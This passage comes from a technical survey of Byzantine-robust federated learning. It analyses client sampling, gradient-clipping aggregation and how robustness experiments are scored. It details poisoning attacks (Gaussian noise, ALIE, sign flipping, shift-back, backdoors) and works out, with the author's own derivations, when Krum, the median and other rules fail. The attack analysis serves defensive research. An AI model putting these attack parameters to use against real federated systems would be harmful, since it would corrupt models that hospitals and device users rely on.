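Increasing the sample from 26 to 57 clients reduces the lowest possible κ by a factor of six. Increasing it from 369 to 1,000 requires far more communication but reduces that minimum by only about a quarter. k/m must stay above 10% however many clients the server samples. Allouah and colleagues call this shrinking benefit the diminishing return. Without attackers, the main error term shrinks in proportion to 1/√(mT), so every additional client continues to help.

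The table also shows why the lower threshold is a poor operating point. When k/m is close to one half, the denominator m − 2k is small, so κ is much larger than k/m. In one of their experiments, m is 26 and k is 11, which makes κ at least 11/4 = 2.75. The remaining term in their theorem is 165κ × (w²/H + 6G²). Even without gradient noise, this term allows a squared gradient length of about 2,700G², or a gradient length of about 52G (own derivation). At such settings, the theorem shows how the error changes but gives no useful estimate of its size.

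More local steps reduce the error from gradient noise. A client's update after H steps is roughly the sum of H gradients, so dividing it by H averages out much of the noise. If w² = 35 and G² = 1, raising H from 5 to 35 reduces w²/H + G² from 8 to 2. Further steps can't reduce it below 1, because the differences between clients' data remain. Clients also have to take smaller steps as H rises, or their models drift apart during local training and the benefit disappears.

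Momentum would also reduce the noise, but Allouah and colleagues leave it out because a client in a large system may take part only a few times, so its earlier gradients are of little use. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) object in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* that without momentum the method remains vulnerable to attacks such as ALIE, which repeat a small push in every round.

### Experiments with sampled clients

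Allouah and colleagues looked for the lower threshold in an experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, on the handwriting dataset FEMNIST. Training lasted 500 rounds, and they varied the sample size from 1 to 56 clients in steps of five. The server set k just below half of the sample size, averaged each update with its nearest neighbours and then took a trimmed mean. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients.

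The simulation partly builds in this failure. When a round contained at most k malicious clients, they flipped the signs of their updates. When it contained more, the program set every model parameter to zero instead of simulating an attack on the aggregation rule. A network of the kind used here cannot recover from this by ordinary training, because its internal signals and the gradients of all its weights are zero (own derivation). The experiment therefore measures how often a round includes more than k malicious clients, but assumes that one such round ruins the model.

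The hypergeometric formula gives the same probabilities without any training (own derivation). With k = ⌊m/2⌋ − 1, the probability that the number of malicious clients sampled exceeds k in at least one of 500 rounds is 88% for 16 sampled clients, 61% for 21, 6% for 26 and 2% for 31. Chance readily explains the failures with 16 or 21 clients. Failure should be rare with 26, so the reported run was either unlucky or failed for another reason.

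In a second experiment, Allouah and colleagues made 15 of the 150 clients malicious. They set the sample size to the lower threshold, which was 26 clients for 500 rounds on FEMNIST (with k = 11) and 29 for 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10 (with k = 13). The condition as stated gives k = 12 and k = 14, but its proof limits the chance of reaching k at all, so one less is enough. They tested sign flipping, inner-product manipulation, ALIE and the mimic attack. In a further test, they varied the number of local steps from 5 to 35 and found that more steps improved accuracy against the stronger attacks, as the theory predicts.

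None of these attacks was Gaussian, but the sample-size condition also applies to Gaussian attacks because it only counts malicious clients. The consequences of breaking it are different, however. A vector of zeros is the worst case for a neural network, whereas independent noise from half of the sample would have little effect on Krum and the geometric median but could ruin a model trained with the median.

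Al-Masri tested client sampling under the ALIE attack with 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, and sampled 20 each round. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. Al-Masri reports the variation between runs for only three of the aggregation rules.

| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 61.2 | 4.7 |
| FedTether, fixed | 60.1 | 4.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.0 | – |
| Coordinate-wise median | 44.4 | – |
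| Multi-Krum | 22.5 | 13.8 |

Al-Masri attributes Multi-Krum's wide variation to the changing number of attackers, and the calculation makes this plausible. A sample contains six malicious clients on average, but 37% of samples contain at least seven and 1.4% contain at least ten. If training lasted 25 rounds, as in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, about 30% of runs would include a round in which at least half of the sampled clients were malicious (own derivation).

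But sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because even with full participation Multi-Krum reached only 38.7% accuracy under ALIE, and its accuracy varied by 9.4 points. That test had ten clients instead of 50, so the difference between the two results reflects both sampling and spreading the data over more clients. A run with all 50 clients in every round would have separated the two effects.

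Strong Gaussian noise would ruin FedAvg here from the first round, because practically every sample of 20 contains at least one malicious client. FedTether would remove the noise in most rounds, but not when ten or more of the 20 updates are noise. The median squared distance, which it uses to judge whether an update is unusual, would then be very large, so no update would look unusual and FedTether would behave like FedAvg for that round (own derivation).

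### Limiting the harm of a malicious majority

Sampling more clients in each round makes a malicious majority in the sample less likely. In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) instead limit the harm such a majority can do. Their server keeps a running estimate of the gradient and changes it only a little in each round.

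1. The server moves the model one step along its current gradient estimate.
2. In most rounds, it samples a few clients. Each client computes the gradient of the same batch at the new model and at the previous one, and sends the difference.
3. The server shortens any difference longer than a limit λ, which is a fixed multiple of the distance the model has just moved.
4. It applies a robust rule to the shortened differences and adds the result to its estimate.
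5. Occasionally, with a small probability r, a larger sample of clients sends full gradients, and the server replaces its estimate with their robust aggregate.

The limit hardly affects honest clients. If the loss function is smooth, moving the model by a distance a changes the gradient by at most La, where L is a constant. In the theory, λ is 2La, twice that maximum. As training converges and the steps get shorter, the limit on malicious clients shrinks too.

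The limit can be tight (own derivation). If the learning rate is 1/(20L) and the current estimate has length 1, the model moves by 1/(20L), so λ is 2L/(20L) = 0.1. Even if every sampled client is malicious, the estimate then changes by at most 10% of its length, as long as the robust rule never returns a vector longer than its longest input. In a model with a million parameters, Gaussian noise with σ = 200 has a length of about 200,000, and the server would shorten it to 0.1.

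Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method on a simple classifier with 15 honest and 5 malicious clients, sampling four clients per round. In the "shift-back" attack they designed for this test, the malicious clients behave honestly until they hold a majority in a round, then send a vector that returns the model to its starting point. They hold a majority in about 3% of rounds (own derivation). The model converged to the solution with clipping, but without it the attack kept returning the model to its starting point.

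The guarantee has drawbacks. An error that enters the estimate stays there until the next full-gradient round, because honest clients send only differences, which do not correct earlier errors. The bound on the final error is therefore proportional to G²/r and grows when full-gradient rounds are rare. Those rounds have no clipping, so they need an honest majority among the sampled clients. If 20% of all clients are malicious, the server can be certain of an honest majority only if it samples more than 40% of all clients, or over 400,000 devices in a system with a million. Allouah and colleagues criticise both the large rounds and the factor 1/r. The theory also requires smaller learning rates than the corresponding method with full participation.

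Methods based on gradient differences often work poorly for neural networks, so Malinovsky and colleagues propose a simpler version for other training methods. The server keeps the previous aggregate, clips each client's difference from it, applies a robust rule to the clipped differences and adds the result to the previous aggregate. This resembles centred clipping, except that the clipping limit depends on the model's last step and the server can use any robust rule. They have no proof for this version. On handwritten digits with 5 of 20 clients malicious, it did at least as well as the same rules without clipping, none of which withstood the shift-back attack.

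Otsuka and colleagues found that this simpler version was unstable on non-IID data and sometimes failed completely. In their own method, DeMoA, the server stores every client's most recent momentum vector. Each round, it applies the robust rule to the new vectors from the sampled clients and the stored vectors from all the others, which it gradually shrinks as they age. The malicious share of the rule's inputs is therefore always b/n, even if every sampled client is malicious.

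The DeMoA experiments used 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, and each client had a 10% chance of joining each round. At that rate, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in about 7% of rounds (own calculation). With centred clipping as the robust rule, ordinary training collapsed within the first pass over the CIFAR-10 data, whereas DeMoA trained stably and reached the highest accuracy in most settings. But DeMoA also did poorly with some other robust rules.

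The proof covers far fewer malicious clients than the experiment. In Otsuka and colleagues' own example, the malicious share b/n must be below 1/600, or about 0.17%, at very low participation, whereas they tested 20%. Storage also limits the method. For the digit recogniser with 1,663,370 parameters, one vector takes about 6.7 megabytes in the usual 32-bit format, so a server with a million clients would have to store 6.7 terabytes. Stored vectors also become outdated when clients rarely return, so DeMoA is better suited to a few dozen organisations than to millions of phones.

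Few experiments combine client sampling with Gaussian noise. Malinovsky et al. and Otsuka et al. test other attacks, and Al-Masri uses Gaussian noise only with full participation. Maric and Abbas list additive Gaussian noise among the attacks they consider, but report training results only for sign flipping. Li et al. deliberately avoid sampling because a random subset may contain more malicious than honest clients, which would break the assumption behind the aggregation rules they compare.

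An experiment could test the failure points calculated above. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, ten sampled per round and strong independent noise, the coordinate-wise median should collapse in about nine out of ten runs of 100 rounds, and Krum should collapse in almost none.

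## How robustness is evaluated and what a Gaussian test shows

A result such as "72% accuracy under attack" depends on which training round the experimenters score, what they compare it with, which attacks they run and how many times they repeat the experiment.

### Which round counts

Final accuracy is the accuracy after the last round, while best accuracy is the highest in any round. If a model reaches 80% and then drops permanently to 10%, its best accuracy is 80% and its final accuracy is 10%. Best accuracy is a fair score only if the operator tests the model after every round and keeps the best copy.

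Final accuracy can mislead too, especially when the server samples clients. Suppose accuracy is normally 80% but drops to 40% in the one round in ten when too many malicious clients join. Nine runs in ten would then end at 80%, and the tenth at 40%. An average over the last part of training would include the bad rounds and give about 76%. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages the accuracy loss over the last 10% of rounds and also measures how much it varies across those rounds.

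### How the baseline changes the verdict

An experimenter needs a baseline to measure how much an attack reduces accuracy. Consider invented figures for two robust rules on a task where plain averaging reaches 82% without attackers. Rule A reaches 80% without an attack, 74% if the malicious clients are absent, and 72% under attack. Rule B reaches 70%, 69% and 69% in the same three cases.

| Measure | Rule A | Rule B | Better rule |
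|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 72 | 69 | A |
| Loss compared with the same rule without an attack | 8 | 1 | B |
| Loss compared with plain averaging without an attack | 10 | 13 | A |
| Loss compared with the same rule without the malicious clients | 2 | 0 | B |

Rule B scores better than rule A on two measures, but it is less accurate in every situation. A server that ignored all updates would show no loss on either measure.

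The last row of the table isolates the damage from the attack by excluding the effect of losing the malicious clients' data. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured both effects in networks of four to six hospitals. For each attacked run, Malkani trained a control without the attacking hospital, using the same seed and batches at the other hospitals.

When the largest hospital was the attacker, the robust rules that give every hospital equal weight lost 7.5 to 10.4 points on skin images because that hospital's data were missing, and only 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the attack. On heart-disease data, the missing data lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 points, and the attack changed it by at most 2.6 points. These figures are averages over several attacks, including Gaussian noise. Without controls to separate the two effects, the whole loss would have looked like a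 failure of the rules.

Rules that weight hospitals by the amount of data did much worse under attack, losing 16.1 to 25.1 points on skin images. The largest hospital holds 53.4% of the training images, and a weighted median always returns the value of a hospital with more than half the weight.

The controls match less exactly under Gaussian noise because Malkani's program draws the noise from the same random stream as the training batches. A separate random generator for the noise would solve this.

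Cost without attack also needs care. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and non-IID data.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack (%) | Cost compared with averaging (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6 | – |
| Norm bounding | 86.6 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 | 0 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2 | 0.4 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 84.6 | 2.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2 | 2.4 |
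| Bulyan | 81.1 | 5.5 |
| Krum | 46.9 | 39.7 |

The zero for the trimmed mean probably means that the tolerance setting k was zero in the runs without attackers, which makes the rule plain averaging. Malkani measured the penalty more realistically by keeping k at 1 or 2 when no hospital was malicious.

### Worst cases and detection rates

A rule's worst case is its lowest accuracy under any attack tested. In Al-Masri's comparison with three malicious clients among ten, Multi-Krum and the geometric median both reached 72.6% accuracy under Gaussian noise, but their worst cases over three attacks were 38.7% and 60.2%, respectively.

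With four or six hospitals and one attacker, the standard formula for ALIE sets the shift to zero, so the attacker sends exactly the average update and the attack does nothing. Malkani excluded those runs. Every rule would have passed them, so they would have added no information to this measure.

Real attackers may also use different methods at the same time. Wang and colleagues tested this with 25 clients, where six malicious clients each used a different attack. In a harder version, 12 clients were malicious, two per attack. Every robust rule was less accurate with 12 attackers than with six. Combining attacks can also help a weaker one go undetected, as in the earlier example of a server that splits clients by their loss.

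Some studies report a detection rate, the share of malicious clients that the server identifies. A high rate does not guarantee a good model. If a server catches 19 of 20 attackers (a 95% detection rate) but the one it misses sends noise with σ = 200, a plain average of the remaining updates is still useless.

Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026) found in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* that poor detection can also do little harm. Conformal prediction turns a model's forecast into an interval that should contain the true value with a chosen probability, here 90%. After training, each client sends the server a histogram and a separate summary of the model's errors on its own data. The server uses the histograms to exclude suspicious clients, then sets the width of the intervals from the remaining clients' summaries.

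In one test, the model predicted the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, and 20 of 100 clients added Gaussian noise to the errors they reported. The server detected 71.5% of these clients with 25 histogram bins and 99.5% with 200, but the average prediction interval narrowed only from 65.6 to 64.5 kelvin.

Coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the intervals, can stay high even when the model is severely damaged. In a test where malicious clients had also added Gaussian noise during training, coverage was 90.0% with both plain averaging and the median. But the intervals were 4.6 times as wide with averaging as with the median, because the method widens them until they cover 90% of cases, however poor the model is.

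### Variation between seeds

A random seed determines the random parts of a run, such as the starting parameters, the order of the examples and the attackers' noise. Malkani found that 10 of 20 runs of plain FedAvg on a breast-cancer dataset collapsed at the benchmark's default learning rate of 0.1, even with no attacker, and therefore lowered the rate to 0.003.

When runs collapse this often, a small experiment can easily show an effect that does not exist (own derivation). Suppose each run collapses with probability 1/2, and a researcher compares five attacked runs with five clean ones.

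1. Let Z be the number of attacked runs that collapse plus the number of clean runs that survive. If the attack has no effect, Z is binomial with ten trials and probability 1/2.
2. The two groups differ by two or more collapses if Z is at most 3 or at least 7.
3. This has a probability of 352/1,024, or about 34%.

Comparing the difference between two results with the spread across seeds shows whether chance could explain the difference. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports results over five seeds for six clients, two of them malicious and working together. Krum's prediction error was 20.6 ± 2.2 (± standard deviation) with k = 1 and 20.8 ± 1.2 with k = 2. The standard error of the difference is √((2.2² + 1.2²)/5), or about 1.1, so chance could easily explain the gap of 0.2. The median's error was 37.3 ± 8.0, which is about 4.5 standard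 errors above Krum's with k = 1, too large a gap for chance to be a plausible explanation (own derivation).

A small spread does not mean that a rule works. The trimmed mean's error in the same test was 84.0 ± 0.0, because it failed in the same way with every seed.

When methods are run with the same seeds, a difference between them can be real even if it is smaller than their standard deviations. Lari and colleagues trained a network to predict the release years of songs, using the same five seeds for each version of their method. Under Gaussian noise, the prediction intervals were 28.9 ± 4.1 years wide when clients sent all their parameters and 27.6 ± 3.5 years wide when they sent 30% of them. The 1.3-year difference is much smaller than either spread, but it could still be consistent across seeds. For example, if three seeds give widths of 24, 28 and 32 with one method and 25, 29 and 33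 with another, both standard deviations are 4, but the difference is 1 for every seed. Researchers who reuse seeds should therefore report how much the difference varies from seed to seed.

### The case for Gaussian noise

Any client can send noise without knowing the others' updates. According to Zhang and colleagues, noise is particularly disruptive late in training, when honest updates vary less.

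Noise can also serve as a rough model of faults. Malkani lists hardware faults, miscalibrated imaging equipment and wrongly mapped labels among the problems that hospitals may have. Independent zero-mean noise is a poor model of a miscalibrated scanner, because the scanner would probably cause a similar error in every round.

Gaussian noise has simple statistics, so researchers can calculate the expected result before they run the test. If the actual result differs, the aggregation rule, its settings or the code may be wrong. For example, Al-Masri's trimmed mean collapsed, although three noise values among ten should have been harmless with a correct trim count.

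If noise from at most k clients pushes a rule's output arbitrarily far from the honest updates, either the rule has no worst-case guarantee or the code contains an error.

Many systems might fail even this easy test. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms and simulators, including products from Google, Microsoft, Huawei and Baidu. By their count, only three offer a robust rule such as Krum or Bulyan.

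### The case against it

Passing a Gaussian test is weak evidence that an aggregation rule is robust, because strong noise is easy to recognise. Most robust rules pass, so the test can't show which of them is best. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Krum, Multi-Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all withstand the Gaussian attack, although it can still do notable damage when the server uses only basic outlier detection.

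Very strong noise can do less harm than moderate noise, for example when 6 of 20 clients are malicious and the server averages only the updates within 1.5s of the honest average (own derivation).

1. If the attackers add noise with σ = 200, the server rejects all six updates, so the noise has no effect.
2. If they add independent noise of length 1.1s, their updates lie about √(1 + 1.1²)s, or 1.49s, from the average. The server accepts them, and the noise shifts the result by √6 × 1.1s/20, or 0.13s.
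3. If they all send the same vector at a distance of 1.5s, they shift the result by 6 × 1.5s/20, or 0.45s.

Testing only with σ = 200 would show no damage from the attack, although coordinated attackers could shift the result by almost half the spread among honest clients.

Lari and colleagues tested both kinds of attack. In their main test, 100 clients trained a model with 50 parameters, and the server sampled ten clients per round. Twenty of the clients were malicious, and each had a 20% chance per round of adding noise with a variance of 0.1. On average, a round contained 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 noisy updates, and about a third of rounds contained at least one (own derivation). The sign-flipping test had 40 malicious clients. The table shows the published errors converted from decibels to mean squared errors, where lower is better.

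| Rule | Gaussian noise | ALIE | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.104 | 0.0101 | Diverged |
| Averaging, clients send 20% of parameters | 0.044 | 0.0131 | 0.0170 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.0045 | 0.0125 | 0.0160 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0160 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.0089 | 0.0132 | 0.0150 |
| Krum | 0.0150 | 0.0193 | 0.0340 |

Plain averaging has by far the largest error under Gaussian noise, 23 times that of the median, but the smallest under ALIE. The ALIE test also used more uneven data, with average inputs per client between −2 and 2 instead of −0.1 and 0.1, so the attack is not the only difference between the tests.

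Comparing rules within one column avoids this problem. In Lari and colleagues' method, each client sends only a random part of its parameters, so less noise reaches the server in each round. Sending 20% of the parameters cut the error of averaging by 58% under Gaussian noise but raised it by 30% under the ALIE attack, which a test with noise alone would not have revealed.

Noise also did the least damage when malicious clients falsified the errors they reported after training and the server did not exclude those clients. On synthetic data, coverage was 91.7% when they added noise to the errors, close to the 90% target. Coverage rose to 100% when they inflated the errors, because the intervals became almost four times as wide.

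### A better Gaussian test

A better test varies the noise level. The most useful scale is the ratio of the noise's length, σ√d, to the spread of the honest updates, s, because the same σ can overwhelm one model and barely affect another.

| What to vary | Possible values | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Noise length σ√d | 0.5, 1.2, 3, 10, 100 and 100,000 times s | Rules that accept weak noise, and clipping thresholds that are too high |
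| Mean of the noise | 0 and 0.3σ | Small errors that add up over many rounds |
| Dependence between attackers | Independent draws, or one shared vector | Rules that work only while attackers are far apart |
| Malicious fraction | 10%, 30% and 45% | The point at which accuracy collapses |
| Client sampling rate | 100%, 50% and 10% | Rounds with more than k malicious updates |

Krum shows why the test should include shared noise. Suppose again that 6 of 20 clients replace their updates, with k = 6, s = 1 and ‖g‖ = 0.5 (own derivation).

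1. An honest update's score is 12 × 2 = 24.
2. If all six attackers send the same noise vector, each malicious update has five neighbours at distance zero. Its other seven neighbours are honest, at a squared distance of 1.25 + σ²d.
3. Krum returns the noise if 7 × (1.25 + σ²d) is less than 24, which means that σ√d is below 1.48.
4. With independent noise, the limit was about 0.95.

At a noise length of 1.2s, Krum would therefore pass if the attackers drew independent noise, but it would return pure noise in every round if they shared a vector. A test with σ = 200 would reveal neither weakness.

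Testing every combination in the table requires 6 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 216 settings, or 2,160 runs per rule with ten seeds. Changing one factor at a time from a standard setting requires 12 settings and 120 runs, but could miss effects that appear only when factors are combined, such as the effect of shared noise of moderate length. Large grids are feasible when the models are small. Malkani completed 54,214 training runs, most of which probably took little compute because the models were linear.

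Researchers should also run each rule without an attack but with k unchanged, and again without the malicious clients. If the server samples clients, they should record how many malicious clients take part in each round, so they can tell whether accuracy collapsed after a round with more than k malicious updates or while there were still k or fewer. The test should also include the ALIE and inner-product manipulation attacks, because even well-designed noise has no consistent harmful direction.

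### Are the usual malicious shares realistic?

In most experiments described so far, 10% to 50% of the clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unrealistic for large systems. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. They argue that an attacker could realistically poison the data of up to 0.1% of clients, or take over the software of up to 0.01% and manipulate their updates directly. They estimate that a suitable device costs about $25, so controlling 0.01% of a billion clients would cost about $2.5 million, and controlling 25% would cost more than $6 billion (own derivation).

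At these levels, plain averaging kept most of its accuracy. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because the same paper elsewhere reports a drop of about 2 points instead of 10 under model poisoning, and about 5 instead of 2 under data poisoning.

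This test leaves open whether averaging would also survive unbounded noise. The model poisoning was already unbounded, with updates multiplied by 10²⁰, but malicious clients rarely took part and the reported figures are the best accuracy in any round. The probability that a malicious client takes part at least once is as follows (own derivation).

1. On CIFAR-10, the server sampled 25 clients in each of 1,000 rounds, making 25,000 selections. On FEMNIST, it sampled 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, which is the same number.
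2. With 0.01% malicious clients, 2.5 of these selections are malicious on average. The chance that none is malicious is e^−2.5, or 8%.
3. On Purchase, the server made only 12,500 selections, so this chance is e^−1.25, or 29%.

An update of size 10²⁰ destroys the model permanently. Without a way to restore it, training would fail in 92% of runs on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, and in 71% on Purchase. The average final accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be about 0.92 × 10% + 0.08 × 86.6%, or 16%, compared with the reported 82.9%. In half of the CIFAR-10 runs, the first malicious client would appear by round 277, so the reported accuracy mainly reflects the model's accuracy before the attack.

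The damage from Gaussian noise depends on σ. If σ = 200, one malicious client among 25 adds noise with a standard deviation of 8 to every parameter, which would ruin the model. The standard deviation falls to 0.0004 if σ = 0.01, and training could easily continue.

The conclusion of Shejwalkar and colleagues can still hold if the operator tests the model after every round and restores the previous version when accuracy collapses. On CIFAR-10, the operator would have to restore the model only two or three times in 1,000 rounds. If 1% of clients were malicious, the operator would have to discard 22% of rounds, which might still be tolerable. At 10%, 93% of rounds would include a malicious client, and restoring the model would no longer be practical (own derivation). The operator also needs suitable test data, and small drops in accuracy would go unnoticed.

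Shejwalkar and colleagues ran their strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points under norm bounding, a simpler protection, and was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean.

The argument for low malicious shares does not apply to small federations. In a network of four hospitals, one malicious hospital makes up 25% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in such networks because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. These conditions make deliberate attacks less likely, but faults can still occur.

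### What recent benchmarks add

Chen and colleagues also call for realistic tests, but they consider malicious shares of 1% to 10% practical, which is 100 to 1,000 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. Chen and colleagues simulate 100 clients and sample ten per round, so even one malicious client takes part in 10% of rounds, or about 200 of 2,000 on CIFAR-10. Strong noise would ruin plain averaging early in training, and the server would have to restore the model about 200 times instead of two or three (own derivation). Whether plain averaging is acceptable therefore depends on which estimate of the malicious share is closer to the truth.

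Their measurements cover backdoors. In ideal conditions, with similar data on every client, equally fast devices and reliable connections, several backdoor attacks succeeded on many datasets. Under more realistic conditions, success varied much more between datasets and from round to round. On the shopping data, one attack had a high success rate at only one share of malicious clients, and the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed there, which would have exposed the attack.

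Chen and colleagues include Gaussian noise in their software but report no results for it. Realistic conditions may weaken noise less than backdoors, because a backdoor has to persist through later honest updates, whereas strong noise can ruin the average in one round.

Coding errors can also distort results. *BackFed*, a 2026 benchmark of backdoor attacks, found that bugs in the official code of several attacks had inflated their reported performance. Shared code makes comparisons more consistent, and Zhang and colleagues have built a common test system with 15 attacks and 17 defences.

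Gaussian noise is easy to check for implementation bugs. In a model with a million parameters, independent zero-mean noise vectors should have lengths close to 1,000σ and pairwise cosine similarities within a few thousandths of zero. A similarity of 1 would mean that the program gave several attackers the same noise by mistake.
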